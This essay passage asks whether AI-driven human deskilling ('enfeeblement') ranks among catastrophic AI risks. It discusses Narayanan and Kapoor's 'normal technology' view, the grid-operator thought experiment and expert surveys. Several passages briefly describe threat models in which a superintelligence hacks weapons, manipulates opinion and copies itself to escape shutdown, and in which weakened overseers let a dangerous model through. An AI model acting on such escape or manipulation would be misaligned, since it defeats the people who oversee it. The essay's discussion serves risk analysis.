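That support would be hardest to maintain after a long period of success. If the AI hadn't failed in twenty years, a company that wanted to cut its three operators could make a strong case that they were a waste of money. Voters would then have to decide whether being able to run their own grid was worth an extra 2 per cent on their bills, even if they never expected to use that ability.

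## The case against ranking enfeeblement among catastrophic risks

A sceptic can accept that AI erodes some skills and still deny that enfeeblement belongs on the same list as engineered pandemics or AI systems that escape control. Those could kill millions of people within months, and nobody has yet seen a society that AI has enfeebled. If keeping people able to run the electricity grid raised bills by 2 per cent, a voter might ask why preventing enfeeblement deserves the money.

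### Plato, calculators and machine code

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about an Egyptian king who is offered writing and predicts that people who rely on it will stop using their memories and will seem wise without being so. Critics later said much the same about other tools, including pocket calculators. *Does AI Make Us Dumber?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, accepts that calculators plausibly made people worse at arithmetic and that GPS may have weakened their mental maps, but argues that people then put their effort into more abstract work.

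The post includes no measurements. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives a more concrete example in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers. He says that since the days of machine code, several waves of tools have each made programmers nearly ten times as productive, yet the number of people employed in software has grown by a factor of roughly 10,000 because there was so much more software to write. Few programmers today could write machine code, and hardly anyone considers the profession enfeebled. On this view, people who raised earlier alarms often correctly predicted which skill would be lost but overestimated how much the loss would matter.

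But those tools still left work for people. Writing stores knowledge, but someone has to read it. A calculator divides only after its user has decided what to divide, and early programming tools produced machine code only after a programmer had worked out what the program should do. If AI also does the more abstract work, people may have no work to move up to. Narayanan mentions that cash machines led banks to open more branches, which still needed tellers for work the machines couldn't do. When phones took over much of that work, American banks began to employ fewer tellers.

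Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep finding tasks that nobody has automated, including some that don't exist yet. This requires people to learn the new tasks before AI does. If a new profession takes four years to train for and AI masters it in three, AI will already be able to do the work when the first students graduate. No earlier tool competed with people for the new work it created, so the long record of false alarms about those tools is weak evidence about a tool that might. That record is still a good reason not to infer enfeeblement from the loss of any single skill.

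### Slow adoption and human supervisors

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their wider view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity, a technology that took decades to transform the economy. Factory owners who simply replaced their steam engines with electric power gained little. The large gains came after they redesigned whole factories around production lines, and those gains hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. Experiences like that should make the owners of power grids cautious too.

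They also predict that more and more human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. Factory workers went through a similar change when they went from making things by hand to monitoring assembly lines. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan compares the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

None of this assumes that AI will stop improving. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) predicts slow effects even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, so evidence against that prediction would have to come from how people use AI rather than from the release of a brilliant new model.

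The evidence from 2026 mostly fits their account, though software fits it less well. In May the journalist Derek Thompson noted that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, unemployment was still under 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising for radiologists, whom many people had expected AI to replace. Narayanan reported in July that over about two years in which AI agents became far more accurate, their reliability, which includes consistency, rose by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent always succeeds at the same 70 per cent of tasks, a company can safely give it those, but someone has to watch an agent with the same success rate whose failures are unpredictable.

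In software, AI has taken over much faster, and by Anthropic's count Claude now writes most of the company's code. Narayanan answers that coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's work, and that deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result are not shrinking. If AI did 80 per cent of that third, it would be doing about 27 per cent of the job. *At a glance*, an index of Narayanan and Kapoor's essays, also lists an August 2026 post reporting, from two case studies, that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Two case studies are a small sample. Narayanan's forecast also explicitly excludes a future break with the past, such as AI that improves itself, though he doubts that this would suddenly put everyone out of work.

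Slow adoption is less reassuring about enfeeblement than about most AI risks, because enfeeblement is also slow. In the imagined control room, the last manual operators retire within 20 years, and a change that took 40 years would outlast most careers. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum post replying to the essay, makes the broader objection that a gradual transformation can still differ in kind from earlier ones. Slow adoption does give people time to train successors, though they may not use it.

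The prediction about supervisors is a better answer to the worry, but the crane is a poor comparison. A crane operator can see whether the beam has landed in the right place, while a lawyer who supervises an AI has to judge whether its argument is sound, which lawyers have learned to do largely by writing arguments themselves. Bainbridge's operators also lost their skill by supervising.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognize part of this problem. They write that if a person has to approve every decision, either she becomes a "rubber stamp" or her company loses business to a less careful one. They prefer periodic audits, monitoring that calls on people only when something looks wrong, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it passes a safety limit. These methods would need far fewer skilled people than constant approval, which makes the problem easier to solve. But someone still has to know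 where to set the limit and how to run the grid after a circuit breaker has stopped the AI.

### If faster dangers come first

People who expect rapid progress have almost the opposite reason for ranking enfeeblement low. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that Narayanan and Kapoor contrast with their own view, describes AI overtaking people at nearly everything within a few years. If something like that happens, people may lose control of AI, or use it to build a terrible weapon, long before an unpractised generation grows up. The skills of people alive today would then matter much more than those of their grandchildren. For example, if grid operators work for 30 years and their ages are evenly spread, only about a sixth of those who learned to work by hand will have retired five years after AI takes over the controls.

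Some people working today could still get worse at their jobs within those few years. The drop in the Polish endoscopists' detection rate, if AI caused it, took only about three months. Law professors at Illinois found that students using chatbots were more prone to critical errors, according to Communications of the ACM. Neither finding shows how AI overseers would fare, and the law students' errors could be a sign of overreliance rather than lost skill. But the overseers who matter most are a small group who review AI-written code inside AI companies, test new models for dangerous behaviour and advise on whether to release them. If a few hundred of these people became worse at finding faults during two or three crucial years, a dangerous system could get past them even if other engineers were as capable as ever.

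This is a serious worry, but it is about deskilling in a few important jobs, which could happen without enfeebling a society. A government that expected very capable AI within five years would have good reason to test and train the people who evaluate AI models before those in most other professions.

A danger that comes later is not necessarily much smaller. Suppose, with invented figures, that some faster AI catastrophe has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and that if people avoid it, permanent enfeeblement has a 10 per cent chance. The overall chance of permanent enfeeblement is then 0.8 × 10 = 8 per cent, not far below 10. Russell's argument is roughly similar, since he presents enfeeblement as the problem that would remain after people had learned to build machines they could control.

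Timing matters more for deciding when to work on enfeeblement. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can usefully plan beyond the next stage of AI. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they say, people could have prepared for an industrial world, but predicting electricity or computers would have been futile. A society with 30 more years' experience of AI would presumably design better remedies for enfeeblement than anyone could now. That is a good reason to postpone most remedies, but not baseline tests of people's skills, which have to be done before the AI arrives.

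### A decline that people could notice and correct

Narayanan and Kapoor list many slow, society-wide harms that AI might cause, including job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. They consider these "unlikely to be existential", though extremely serious. Loss of skill is not on their list, but it would fit there. Critch and Krueger, who take enfeeblement more seriously than most, also class it as a condition that makes a catastrophe more likely rather than as a catastrophe in itself.

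This judgement rests on an expectation that people would notice a slow decline and respond. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, gave a short version of that argument in 2016 when asked about AI causing human extinction: "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call it the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. It holds that before an AI could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy and fail to switch the AI off, and that they could stop at each of these checkpoints.

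Swoboda and colleagues find this unconvincing for a hostile superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds people in almost every intellectual task. Once it existed, it could hack into weapons systems, manipulate public opinion and copy itself to other computers before anyone turned it off. People might do better to stop development before then, but they would have to recognize the danger in time and agree to act. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development, no leading company joined.

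Much of this reply doesn't apply to enfeeblement, because an aligned AI would not be trying to prevent people from recovering. The argument from checkpoints is therefore stronger here than in the case it was made for. But getting people to act together would still be difficult, and enfeeblement has no obvious checkpoints. People could refuse to build a superintelligence, whereas accepting one more piece of good advice hardly seems like a decision. People would also have to notice the decline using the judgement that was declining, and they might get used to it instead, as the people in Forster's story got used to the bad music.

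A slow decline can also end in sudden harm. If an AI ran a country's electricity, water and hospitals for 30 years and then failed in a single week, many people could die before anyone learned to do without it. That would be a catastrophe even if the survivors rebuilt everything within ten years. But it would require both enfeeblement and a separate cause, such as a software fault, a war or a solar storm.

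Another argument that Swoboda and colleagues examine holds that AI is dangerous only in combination with human frailties such as limited knowledge, complacency and recklessness, so society should work on those frailties and needn't spend much on studying AI takeover scenarios. They doubt this conclusion, partly because finding out which frailties matter may require research on those scenarios. If the argument is even partly right, it makes enfeeblement more important, though again as a contributing condition, because people who had stopped learning and checking would be more ignorant and more complacent.

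Whether enfeeblement could be an existential risk in its own right depends on the definition of "existential risk." Swoboda and colleagues use the term mainly for extinction. They complain that writers on both sides use "catastrophic" and "existential" loosely, and give the 2023 overview by Hendrycks and colleagues as an example. Even under a definition that covers more than extinction, enfeeblement would have to be irreversible to qualify, and that would take several separate failures.

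| What permanent enfeeblement requires | What would be enough to prevent it |
|---|---|
| Every society loses the essential skills, or those that keep them can't help the rest | One country that still trains engineers by hand and accepts foreign students |
| Nobody can get usable instruction | Records or AI systems that can teach, and equipment to practise on |
| People don't want to relearn, or can't organize themselves to do it | A government that pays for training, or a determined minority |
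| Whoever controls the essential systems keeps people away from them | Owners or officials who let people back in |
| All this stays true for every later generation | One generation for which it doesn't |

If the five were independent and each had an even chance of happening, the chance of all five would be 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. They are probably not independent, because a single worldwide AI provider that nobody could challenge might bring about several of them together. If all five always occurred together, the chance would be 50 per cent. The table therefore supports the sceptics only to the extent that societies remain different from one another. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a recovery need not restore today's institutions or technology. A society that could no longer run a continental grid might still manage with small local ones, which makes the second requirement harder to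 meet.

How quickly people could relearn lost skills would affect how much they suffered in the meantime. Speed alone would not determine whether the loss was permanent, because people could still recover even if it took them a century.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether its true probability is zero but research could find out. They apply the term to catastrophic misalignment, where an AI acts against its developers' or users' intentions with disastrous results. Permanent enfeeblement seems speculative in the same sense, since societies may always be able to relearn what they need. But researchers could try to resolve that uncertainty, as astronomers did with an asteroid. In early 2025, they gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question.

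### Whether it distracts from present harms

Some critics object to talking about long-run AI risks at all. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and a 2023 editorial in *Nature* have argued that talk of future catastrophe distracts from the harm AI already does, such as spreading misinformation and treating people unfairly.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as an argument in two steps. First, talk of existential risk is supposed to increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy discussions, allow AI companies to direct those discussions towards the future, and lead politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. Second, these four effects are supposed to distract people from present harms.

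They find little evidence for either step. ChatGPT's success explains the rush of investment more simply than fear of extinction does. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. They also cite a review by Erich Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady as concern about existential risk rose. They accept that there may be some distraction, because different risks sometimes call for different measures.

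Their evidence is fairly thin. Grunewald's review is a blog post, most of the political examples come from the United States over about two years, and one of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The paper shows that critics haven't established that distraction happens, but it doesn't rule distraction out.

Enfeeblement is less exposed to this objection than most long-run risks because it begins with harms people can study now. A school that makes students solve some problems without AI helps those students whether or not civilization is in danger. Someone who cares only about present harms could support that measure, as well as better training for doctors who use AI. Present and future concerns overlap less for a power grid that has worked for decades, where regular drills for an emergency that may never come cost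 money that could go to schools or hospitals.

The present-day forms of enfeeblement also make the risk easy to exaggerate. A campaigner can use a mathematics class as evidence that the danger is real, then describe its severity in terms of a helpless civilization, though no study connects the two. The first of the four supposed effects may also be a problem. A warning that AI will be so good that people forget how to run the world flatters the companies that sell it and could help them attract investors, but nobody seems to have tested whether it does.

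### What surveys of experts measure

Surveys don't settle how enfeeblement ranks against other AI risks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), the largest of them, reports answers from 2,778 researchers. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Because that wording covers very different outcomes, a researcher who feared only an engineered plague and one who feared only a slow loss of human control could both have answered 5 per cent. More than half of the respondents also thought that six scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern, among them misinformation, authoritarian control and worsening inequality. Those answers measure how worried researchers were about each scenario, not how likely or how bad they thought it would be.

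Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all such probabilities. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no past cases to work from, as insurers do with car crashes, and no precise model, as poker players do with a deck of cards. Their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. If this criticism is right, low estimates for enfeeblement are as unreliable as high ones.

They would choose policies that do some good whichever forecast proves correct. One such policy is keeping trained operators available, because storms and cyberattacks can bring down a grid whether or not AI runs it. But these policies are not necessarily popular. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue for making society more resilient instead of restricting what AI companies can release, but they acknowledge that governments have so far been reluctant to pay for resilience.
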